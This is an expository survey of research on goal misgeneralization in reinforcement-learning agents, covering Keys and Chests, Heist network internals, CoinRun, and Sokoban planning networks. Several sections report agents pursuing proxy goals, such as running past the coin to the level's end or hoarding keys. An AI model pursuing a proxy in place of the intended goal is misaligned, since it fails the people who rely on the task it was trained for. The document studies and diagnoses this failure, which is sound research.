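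In Keys and Chests, a variant of Heist that Langosco and colleagues built, the agent went out of its way to collect every key although it needed only half of them. This is another case in which the apparent goal, collecting keys, could not have earned the reward alone, because keys bring no reward until the agent opens a chest.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a training level fails to distinguish a proxy goal from the true one if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. The paper proves that standard training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy if levels that do distinguish the two are rare enough. That condition does not hold for "collect keys" in Keys and Chests, because a policy could collect every key, avoid the chests and earn no reward. The trained agent must therefore have had some tendency to visit chests. Langosco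 and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests".

On the test levels, the agent usually chose keys over chests. Training did little to discourage detours, since a 50-step detour lowers the discounted value of a chest by only about 5%. Langosco and colleagues add that collecting keys may have been easier to learn because the agent reaches keys more often than it earns reward.

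The top-right corner of the screen shows the keys that the agent holds. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these keys instead of opening the remaining chests. Because it already had them, this looks more like a tendency to approach anything on the screen that resembles a key than a goal of possessing keys. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so the agent would usually have used its keys quickly, and this tendency would rarely have reduced its reward. Langosco and colleagues did not report how often the agent pursued the displayed keys or look inside its network, so the explanation remains untested.

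Useless keys also attract at least one language model agent, which learned in a very different way. Arghal and colleagues had the agent search a grid for a goal square and added a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the attraction came from text rather than from rewards in the grid.

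### One score for each object

Keys and chests have different functions, so the agent's choices between them don't give a clean measure of preference. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used objects that differ only in colour and shape. They trained 12 agents in 8 by 8 mazes, each to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, for a total of 108 agents. They tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 episodes for each.

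Brown and Young tested whether a single score for each object could explain an agent's choices. In their model, the probability of choosing A over B is

1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If the agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores of A and B differ by about 1, and so do those of B and C. The scores of A and C then differ by about 2, so the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses would not fit any set of scores.

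Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore ranked the objects fairly consistently, although training had never required them to choose between most of these objects.

Either a single objective or a set of heuristics could produce a consistent ranking. The agents tended to pursue objects that shared a feature with their training goal, especially its shape. If an agent has one pull toward crosses and another toward red things, adding the pulls together gives every object a score, without a separate part of the network to compare the objects. Running 100 episodes per pair of objects also averages over differences in distance, which strongly affected the mouse's choices between the cheese and the corner.

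The effects of a second round of training are harder to explain if training simply replaces the contents of a goal slot. The agent still placed some value on features of the first goal even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more, and it valued the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then black crosses would come to value crosses more but value black only a little.

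Policy gradients can explain this. Once moving toward crosses reliably takes the agent to its goal, its actions rarely lead to higher returns than the critic's estimate, so the advantages are small and the weights for other features change little. The result is good evidence that training history shapes what an agent pursues, but it comes only from behaviour.

Preferences can also depend on how an agent recognizes its target. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape, whereas shape usually mattered more in Brown and Young's agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated the colour preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the game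 and testing them on more than 10 million episodes. They attributed it to how the agents had learned to detect the goal object, so the apparent preference for yellow things may come from perception.

### An agent with three keys and a gem

The University of Cape Town thesis studied the internals of an agent trained to play Heist, a game with several targets. *EnvGen* (2024) explains that in the standard game only stealing the gem counts toward the score, so the keys are useful only for reaching it.

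In the cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time, although an agent that planned its route to the gem would have walked straight there. Whenever a training level contained a blue key, that key was the right first target. An agent could therefore have earned full reward in training by following a fixed priority order (blue, green, red, gem), without understanding what the locks do. This agent may have learned such an order, or it may have inferred from the keys on the screen that there must be locks somewhere.

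Adding 4.8 at every position in the last convolutional layer overrode this order and sent the agent to the green key instead. Because the edit was uniform, it contained no information about the key's location, so the network still had to find the key and a route to it. The edits to the cheese channels, by contrast, gave the later layers a target location.

The edit may still have changed what the agent perceived. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a normal episode to −0.8 near the end. If the offset works by imitating this rise, as the author suggests, it makes the agent misperceive how far the game has progressed, not where an object is.

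This explanation does not easily fit the results from other layers. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.3 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time, but in the last convolutional layer, the author had to subtract a number to send it there. A simple rule that higher activations mean a later stage of the game would not predict both results.

An offset of 4.8 is also well within the range of that one channel's average, but adding it to every channel at once may create a combination that never occurs in normal play. The author accepts that the offset may work through a different mechanism from the one that normally selects a target. Shih and colleagues raise the same possibility for edits to language models.

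### Marking the places still to visit

Strongly negative activations mark the regions that the agent still has to visit, a pattern the thesis calls spatial gating. The author suggests that these negative values suppress future targets until it is time to pursue them.

In the clamping test, the author held the activations in chosen regions at zero. If negative values suppressed a target, this should have made the agent more likely to go there, but it stayed away. The negative values seem instead to mark places as worth visiting.

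The marks belong to places, not to particular objects, since shuffling the objects made no difference. The 13 channels that were enough to produce this effect were not fully interchangeable, and leaving out one lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

Spatial gating doesn't explain why the agent prefers the blue key. Clamping three of the four arms left only one marked place, so the agent had nothing to choose between. A more informative test would be to clamp only the arm with the blue key and record which of the other three objects the agent goes to. If it usually chose the green key, the order of priority would still hold without the first target. Researchers could then look for the part of the network that imposes the order.

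The author also trained probes to read the current target and the direction of the next move. In the convolutional layers after the first, the probes identified the target with 96.6% to 99.3% accuracy. Accuracy for direction peaked later, at 67.3% in the second fully connected layer. The author concluded that the network first identifies the target and then computes how to reach it.

The probes are weak evidence that the network has selected a target by the middle layers, though that sequence is plausible. The keys remaining on the screen determine which target is next, so a probe could succeed just by detecting them. The probe's failure in the first layer is also misleading. It identified the target only 20% of the time, yet five individual channels in that layer detected the blue key with over 90% accuracy.

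### Whether the channels are really shared

A network that appears to use the same channels for several objects may encode each object as a different combination of channels. To check for this, the author trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express a layer's activations using more units, with only a few active at a time. Ideally, each unit corresponds to a single feature. For each of two layers, the author trained five autoencoders, each with four times as many units as the layer had channels.

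The autoencoders' units behaved much like the original channels, in that setting a single unit to different values could send the agent to different objects. If the network had a separate code for each object, some units should have responded only to the blue key, others only to the green key, and so on. The autoencoders had not lost anything important, since replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction left the agent with 99.6% of its original performance for one layer and 102% for the other.

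This makes it less likely that the sharing is an illusion, but how much less depends on how sparse the units were. If they weren't sparse enough, an autoencoder with so many units could reproduce the activations almost perfectly by copying the channels. It would then show the same sharing whether or not a better description existed.

In some ways, shared channels are what one would expect if an agent had a goal slot. The maze agent's cheese channels track one kind of object, but the Heist agent uses one set of channels for four targets and can still navigate when its target changes. This resembles the general-purpose routine Wentworth described, which takes its target as an input.

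However, nobody can yet write an arbitrary target into these channels. The author found the offsets by trial and error. Clamping is more predictable, but it only removes places from consideration. The evidence therefore fits the weak version of the separable-goal view, in which many skills use a shared variable, better than the strong version. It fits a fixed list of priorities just as well, since a network could use such a list to choose among the places it has marked.

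It is also unclear whether having several targets led this network to share its channels. The maze and Heist agents differ in game, training levels and network size. The Heist network needed an unlimited supply of levels to learn the game, while a full-sized network can learn it from a limited set. The author recommends testing other games and architectures, and notes that most of the results come from one of 60 saved versions of a single network. Spatial gating appeared in other versions, but the roles of individual channels changed during training.

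A good replication would train the small network on the cheese mazes and the 15-layer network on Heist, with several random initializations for each. If both networks shared channels in Heist and neither did in the cheese mazes, the number of targets would be the likely cause. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that researchers can retest a preference on a thousand agents if the game is simple enough, but the Heist findings have had no comparable test.

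Brown and Young's agents would also be good to study, because their choices already provide a score for each object. Researchers could check whether objects with higher scores produce stronger activations in shared channels, then strengthen or weaken those activations at one object's location. If strength determines the choice, the agent should choose that object more or less often, by about the amount the formula predicts for the new score.

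## What the CoinRun agent pursues and what its network values

An agent has less need to track its target's location in CoinRun than in the mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to the end wall. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, which also ended the episode. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

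### How completely the agent ignores the coin

An agent that ignored the coin would still touch it sometimes, because the coin is often on the way. The researchers therefore worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. The trained agent touched the visible coin somewhat more often than this, even though every coin in its training had been at the end of the level. Seeing the coin therefore has some effect on its moves. A weak pull toward coins alongside a strong pull to the right would explain this, and policy gradients produced this kind of mixture in the toy mouse.

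The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a fraction of the levels. Randomizing just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomizing more reduced it further. One reader of an early version of the results noticed that the 2% had cut failures to about a third, and that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of levels with random coins grew. The reader guessed that these agents had learned that running to the right was not enough but had not become good at the alternative.

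Having 2% of levels with a displaced coin is enough, even though an agent that always runs right loses at most 2% of its average reward on such a mixture. This is probably because the agent soon completes the ordinary levels reliably, so the advantages there shrink toward zero and those levels stop changing the weights much. In a level with a displaced coin, the agent earns either 10 or nothing, so the advantages stay large. These few levels can then have an influence on training far greater than their share of the mixture.

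Both accounts of the agent's internals are equally consistent with the fix. Training may have replaced "the end of the level" with "the coin" in a goal slot, or it may have strengthened a weak pull toward coins until it outweighed the pull to the right.

### What the critic expects at the end of the level

The critic's estimate should rise as the player gets closer to the coin. When the player is 100 steps away and has a 95% chance of getting there, the estimate should be 10 × 0.95 × 0.999^100, or about 8.6. Just before the player reaches the coin, it should be nearly 10. If there is no coin, the correct estimate is zero everywhere.

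Langosco and colleagues collected the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic apparently learned to predict reward from the end of the level itself.

The researchers also made heatmaps of the pixels that most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they accepted that the coin might matter somewhat. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, made heatmaps for five other CoinRun agents. Those agents were trained on only 10 levels and the coin was never moved, so the maps can't separate the coin's influence from the wall's.

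Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the actor had learned the same thing as the critic. If it had, the agent should have stopped next to the wall or turned back after passing through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. In the episode they show, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training.

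The researchers concluded that the actor's behavioural objective is to move right, while the critic assigns high value to the wall. This is the clearest case of actor-critic disagreement in these agents, and it is evidence against a goal that both outputs share. However, the agent would also go through the wall if it had a goal slot that only the actor used and that slot contained "as far right as possible".

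Training also helps explain the disagreement. Every successful training episode ended at the coin, so the network had no training data from the far side of the wall, and both outputs there were extrapolations. Pressing right had been a good choice almost everywhere, so the actor could do well without tracking its progress through the level. The critic had to distinguish the start of a level from the end, and the wall was a reliable cue.

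*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives a more general reason to expect this. In its main example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. An ideal actor only needs to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject. A critic must also predict future reward, which depends on the parts further down the line.

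They then trained PPO agents on Procgen games, some with separate networks for the actor and the critic and others with one shared network. They measured mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. Compared with the shared network's activations, the separate actor's contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in and 23% more about which action it had just taken. The separate critic's activations contained 35% more information about the level and 48% less about the action.

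These figures show that the actor's and critic's training objectives favour different information, so if the two share a network, an activation that tracks the end wall may be there only for the critic. The figures don't describe Langosco and colleagues' agent, whose actor and critic do share their convolutional layers.

### A coin feature that seemed to matter

Two years before Langosco and colleagues' paper, another team examined the network of a different CoinRun agent and found that its critic did respond to coins. They had trained the network, which had five convolutional layers, for about 2 billion steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. Most of what they could interpret was in the third layer. They compressed that layer's 32 channels into a few combined channels, called features, and found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

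To measure how much each feature contributed to the critic's estimate, they used a method called integrated gradients. Let a be the activations in the layer, and let F(a) be the estimate that the rest of the network computes from them. The method scales all the activations up from zero to their actual values and keeps track of how sensitive the estimate is to each one along the way. The attribution of activation i is

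aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα,

and the attributions add up to F(a) − F(0). A positive attribution means that the feature raised the estimate. Coins usually had positive attributions, and buzzsaws and enemies usually had negative ones.

The team also checked some of these features by editing the network. They changed the next layer's weights so that the buzzsaw feature no longer affected it, then did the same for the feature for enemies moving left in a separate copy of the network. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each network failed because of each kind of object.

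| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Editing the agent to blind it to buzzsaws made it about 34 times as likely to die on one, without measurably harming its other skills. Blinding it to enemies moving left also increased its collisions with enemies moving right, but enemies can change direction, so some may have been counted in both groups.

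The edit only partly blinded the network to buzzsaws. The original network failed 32.20% of levels because of buzzsaws when they were invisible on the screen, far more than the edited network did when they were visible. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting them. Similarly, editing all eleven of the maze agent's cheese channels worked less well than moving the cheese.

These edits show that the feature for an obstacle can control how the agent reacts to it. The team didn't blind an agent to the coin feature, so the edits don't show whether the same is true for coins. The attributions for that feature measured its contribution to the critic's estimate, not to the actor's moves. If the agent merely runs right, removing its coin feature should hardly affect how many ordinary levels it completes, even if the critic's estimates change.

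### The same network with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues tested the 2020 network on levels with displaced coins. Like their own agent, the network ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. The coin's positive attribution also generally disappeared. When they searched for features again using the new levels, they found several that responded to coins together with something else, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none that seemed to detect coins regardless of context. They called these results somewhat inconclusive, since the network was clearly sensitive to coins in some way.

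One of the researchers who built the 2020 network agreed that its agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had several reservations about the analysis of its features. One was that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, which shows the player's speed as two grey squares in the corner of the screen. The levels with displaced coins came from the Procgen version, which lacks those squares, so some of the difference in the features might have come from this change rather than from the coin's position.

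The project had also used the altered levels both to find the features and to measure their attributions, so the coin feature might still have contributed to the estimate but too weakly to be selected. He suggested finding the features on ordinary levels and then measuring those same features on the altered ones. He also warned against reading too much into the example images, which show the cases that activate a feature most strongly. A feature that gives coins only a little weight could still have coins in most of its examples.

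His most useful suggestion was to find out where in the network the coin's influence is lost. If the coin feature is less active when the coin is in an unusual place, the early layers have partly failed to detect it, which would be a problem of perception. If the feature is just as active but no longer raises the estimate, the later layers are treating the coin differently, which would be closer to a matter of what the network values. He expected a mixture.

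There is some reason to suspect the early layers. The player is always in the centre of the picture, and the coin in ordinary levels is always ahead, so coins never appeared in the left half of the network's training images. A coin the player had already passed would be new to the network. The 2020 team also saw the critic's estimate jump from 95% to 98% for one step when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall. The network had apparently mistaken the shape for a coin, as one would expect if its coin detector relied partly on the wall.

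The later layers could produce the same pattern. In a hypothetical network, let c be 1 when a coin is visible and 0 otherwise, let w be defined the same way for the end wall, and let the critic's estimate be c × w. At the end of an ordinary level, both are 1, and integrated gradients gives each an attribution of one half. When the coin is in the middle of the level and the end wall is out of view, c is still 1 but its attribution is zero. The network detects the coin in both cases, but the critic uses that information only when the end wall is visible.

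That cannot fully explain the result for Langosco and colleagues' own agent, because removing the coin from the end of the level would lower the product to zero, and their critic's estimate didn't fall. The 2020 team had pointed out that when a coin and a long wall always appear together, a network that should raise its estimate by 2% could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Training doesn't favor either split, so the two teams' agents may have divided the credit differently.

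A feature can look like a goal representation on ordinary levels and stop working when the coin moves. An attribution map made only on ordinary levels would have suggested that the agent was pursuing coins. This coin feature appears to fail the context test that a goal slot has to pass.

### A goal as the best description of behaviour

The CoinRun agent's behavioural objective is to reach the end of the level. A behavioural objective describes only what an agent does, and Langosco and colleagues' formal criterion for goal misgeneralization also uses only behaviour. The criterion comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain a system either by its mechanism or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when they describe it by a rule from inputs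 to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by what it optimizes.

Let τ be a path through the environment. The criterion compares two probabilities,

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × prior(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × prior(d),

where R runs over possible goals and d over possible rules. With even prior odds between the two descriptions, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agent/(p_agent + p_device).

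Langosco and colleagues tried this on scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid. Any accessible square could be the goal, and the imagined agent usually took one of the best steps toward its goal but sometimes made a mistake. The devices' only input was the type of square directly ahead, in the direction of their last move. The table gives the negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

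| How the path was made | Agents | Devices | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method gives the intended answer for all four kinds of path, but the answer depends on which rules count as devices. Suppose a player takes ten steps to the right, and only one goal and one rule predict this, each giving every step a probability of 0.9. The path has a probability of 0.9^10, or 0.35, under both. If there are 100 equally likely goals and 20 equally likely rules, p_agent is 0.0035 and p_device is 0.017, so the probability of an agent is about 17%. With 1,000 rules instead of 20, the probability of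 an agent for the same path is about 91%.

This matters for CoinRun because its levels run from left to right, and "keep moving right and jump over obstacles" is a simple rule that describes the agent's behavior well. A short list of reactions might therefore explain the agent's path as well as a goal does. In the grid, by contrast, the shortest path to a distant square can include turns that a device looking one square ahead cannot predict. Langosco and colleagues didn't compute the two probabilities for CoinRun. They acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that their criterion also requires low reward, but that they never formally define how low.

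The formula makes no assumptions about the network's internals, so even a purely reactive system can count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without any tree search by mapping board positions to moves. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. They consider a thermostat a borderline case, because the mechanical description "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal-based description "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

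Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization. Their agent meets their definition of goal misgeneralization even if it has no internal search or stored objective.

Others doubt that the line between agents and devices is a fact about the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats it as optional to describe a system as an agent, allows many descriptions of the same behaviour, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask, for example, whether a mouse that goes to cheese wants this piece, any piece or just an end to its hunger.

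They believe that looking inside a network doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which goal an internal state represents. This is a fair warning about probes, since one trained on ordinary CoinRun levels could be labelled "coin", "wall" or "end of the level" with equal accuracy. But the permeable wall did distinguish between two possible goals, because an agent trying to reach the wall would stop there, while one trying to go right would keep going. Experiments like this can rule out some descriptions of a goal, even if they never narrow them down to one.

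Arghal and colleagues point out another limit of behavioural tests: an agent may fail to reach a target because it lacks the ability. The CoinRun agent can clearly move and jump, but it may be unable to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. Its behaviour would look the same whether it could not recognize the coin or was not pursuing it.

### How the training levels shape the target

Langosco and colleagues changed how often the coin moved in CoinRun. In the maze, they enlarged the top-right region where the cheese could appear, and agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising because going to the corner had become an imperfect way to earn reward. Agents can evidently keep a moderately useful habit even when training regularly includes levels where it isn't enough.

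The share of such levels needed varies between tasks. In one task from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner of a maze, and standard training produced corner-seeking agents until about 10% of the levels separated the proxy goal from the true one. In another, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and 1% was enough to stop agents from going to the dish instead of the cheese. CoinRun's 2% is therefore not a general rule, and Langosco and colleagues didn't test smaller shares.

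The paper's theorem about rare levels assumes that training finds only an approximately optimal policy. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and an agent that always goes to the corner earns 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in distinguishing ones. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, its average return is 0.99. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore end with this agent. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, because it does not model which of several nearly optimal policies training tends to find.

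The proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. The corner-seeking agent has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in distinguishing ones. An adversary that looks for high regret will therefore keep choosing distinguishing levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese. The paper proves that if training brings the agent's worst-case regret within a small margin of the minimum, its return under any mixture of the available levels is within the same margin of the best possible.

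In practice, the adversary stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL, a more advanced version, also makes small edits to stored levels to produce similar ones. In the task with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods prevented the failure when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. With exact regret calculations, ACCEL prevented it in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tested, down to one in 100,000.

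Computing exact regret requires solving each level, which is easy in a small maze but not in most tasks. The practical alternative is to treat the agent's highest return so far in a level as the best possible. This underestimates its regret if it has never done well in that level. For this reason, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training in a version of Keys and Chests. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels and some way of reaching them.

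In one of the paper's tests, the researchers placed the cheese in 122 different positions in a maze, keeping the walls and starting square the same. Agents succeeded in a larger share of positions as training included more distinguishing levels or used a better adversary. This gradual increase looks more like a tendency that extends to new situations as training rewards it there than like training replacing "corner" with "cheese" in a goal slot, which might be expected to produce success in all positions at once. Weak navigation or poor detection of distant cheese could also explain the gradual increase. The maps show only one trained agent for each setting.

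### Different seeds and earlier goals

Even training on the same levels doesn't always produce the same target. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line in most of its 102 choices, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the gem was easier for it to see. Shrinking the picture to the agent's resolution made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time.

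The researchers removed this problem by redrawing the objects, and their first agent still preferred the yellow gem. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

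The explanation is that a yellow object has high values in the image's red and green channels and a low value in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find it through either red or green. An agent that relies on green can detect a green line just as well as a yellow gem. With the backgrounds blacked out, the agents' preference for green over red lines predicted 56% of the variation in their preference for yellow gems over red lines. The apparent preference for yellow therefore depends largely on which channel an agent happened to learn to use, though the remaining variation means that something else also matters.

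Of 512 agents trained with different random seeds to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Many findings about maze and CoinRun internals come from one or a few trained networks, so a feature or preference found in one network may not appear in another trained the same way.

Brown and Young nevertheless predicted their agents' preferences fairly well from their training history alone. Their method gives each colour and shape a hidden value and simulates how training would change it. In a simplified version, an object's score is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises those values equally until its score reaches a fixed target, say 2.

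Training on red crosses then gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a black cross, it already scores 1 for being a cross, so training adds only 0.5 each to cross and black. The agent ends up with values of 1.5 for cross, 1 for red and 0.5 for black. Black would have reached 1 if the agent had trained only on black crosses. Red keeps its value even though it no longer brings any reward. The full method also lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another.

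The method used one set of 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, and a version fitted only on agents with one training stage predicted the preferences of those with two. It did better than a version that considered only the latest goal. However, a version that ignored the order of the two stages did almost as well, so the method mostly captures which features earned reward, and the order matters less.

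The same arithmetic might explain the CoinRun agent's slight attraction to coins. If the coin and the end of the level always occur together, both gain value, and the one that the network learns faster gains more. If that is the end of the level, the agent would be strongly attracted to it and only weakly attracted to a displaced coin. This is only an analogy, because Brown and Young didn't test CoinRun and "right" is a direction, not an object with a colour and shape. Their hidden values are also summaries of behaviour that nobody has matched to activations in the agents' networks.

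A policy that people can read avoids some of this guesswork. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the observation that ends in an action. In one grid world, the goal was always in the top-right corner during training and the lava was always in the same place. Readers could see from the tree that the agent had learned a route for that arrangement instead of a way to find the goal. After retraining with the goal and lava in varying places, the agent solved the randomized levels, and its tree was still readable.

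## Sokoban networks that plan, and where the target enters the plan

Sokoban is a better game than CoinRun for finding plans and the goals behind them, because a Sokoban agent has to get the order of its moves right from the start, while a CoinRun agent can do well by reacting to whatever is in front of it.

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Each push moves a box one square, and the player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner can never leave it. A box against a straight wall can only slide along the wall, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it away. If there is no target along that wall, the level can no longer be solved, although the player can keep moving. A box can also block the only corridor to the other boxes. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets, in new places each time, on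 a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

### A network that runs three times before each move

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without built-in planning machinery. Their agent's network, the DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), is a stack of recurrent convolutional layers. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation per square of the level. The standard version has three layers and runs the whole stack three times, called ticks, before each move. The last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so each move follows nine layers of computation in sequence, plus what the network computed on earlier moves.

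The DRC learns from reward alone, with no rules and no simulator for trying out moves. It receives 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box it puts on a target, −1 for each box it takes off one, and a small penalty for every step. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large convolutional network without recurrence and 56% for a network whose structure imitates a planning algorithm. Its success rate fell by only 3.5% when it was tested on levels with seven boxes after training on four.

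Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. A planner should do better with more time, so they held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing on the same picture. On medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker trained network had failed ten times in a row, DRC networks solved about 5% more levels with the extra steps. A recurrent network without the grid layout didn't improve.

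This suggests planning, but a network might also use extra steps only to process a complicated picture more thoroughly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers had to look at what changes inside the network while the agent stands still.

### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC for two billion steps and gave it the same kind of extra time. Six extra steps raised its success rate on medium levels from 76.6% to about 81%. The agent solved 6.9% of the levels only with the extra steps, but failed 2.2% that it had solved without them. Beyond 16 extra steps, the success rate fell slightly.

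Much of the benefit came from not pushing boxes too early. In the levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one of these levels, the agent without extra time moved one box a square to the right, then blocked a second box's way while pushing a third toward its target. When it waited six steps, it pushed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

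The team also noticed that the agent sometimes gives itself extra time by walking in a circle and returning to the same square without touching a box, which they call pacing. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 in their version of the game, so pacing is a waste unless it improves the agent's later moves. They recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, and most of the cycles began within the first five steps.

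Several results suggest that most pacing serves to give the network more time to compute. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with an extra action, waiting, that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agent waited instead of walking in circles, while the total time it spent on the two stayed about the same.

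Training would reinforce pacing because six wasted steps lose only 0.6 points, while a wrong push can forfeit the 10 points for finishing. But the agent can learn this without representing that it needs more time to plan. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored 31%, against 12.8% for always answering yes, so the network may not keep track of cycles at all. The agent also circles until time runs out after making a level unsolvable, when more planning can't help. It may circle whenever the network doesn't strongly favor a next push, which helps early in a level but not after such a mistake.

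### Reading the plan one square at a time

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed a DRC that they had trained for 250 million steps, to find out what the network computes in the extra time. They guessed that a Sokoban plan would consist of facts about single squares, and chose two: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

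Suppose the agent will push a box two squares to the right and then one square down. The first two squares on the box's route are labeled "right", the third is labeled "down", and squares that no box will leave are labeled "never". The researchers can only assign these labels after the episode, because they depend on what the agent goes on to do. A probe that reads them at the start is therefore predicting the agent's later pushes.

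The probes were simple. Each had 160 weights and used only one layer's 32 activations at a given square. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained probes on the raw description of the level. The activation probes did far better at all three layers. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the control probes a lot but hardly helped the activation probes. This suggests that the network stores the plan for a square at that square, and that the probes are not just computing the plan from the level.

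The researchers then drew the probes' readings as arrows on the level after each tick. The arrows join into routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grow forward from a box, others grow backward from a target, and several grow at once. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it saves work because each half covers only part of the distance.

The agent's planned routes sometimes change. In one level, the first plan took a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box, and within a few ticks a longer route replaced the first. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target. One box could not reach any other target, and the other box's route switched to a target at the top. Bush and colleagues regard this as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. The pictures show better routes replacing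 bad ones, but they come from levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, and they don't show what removes a bad route.

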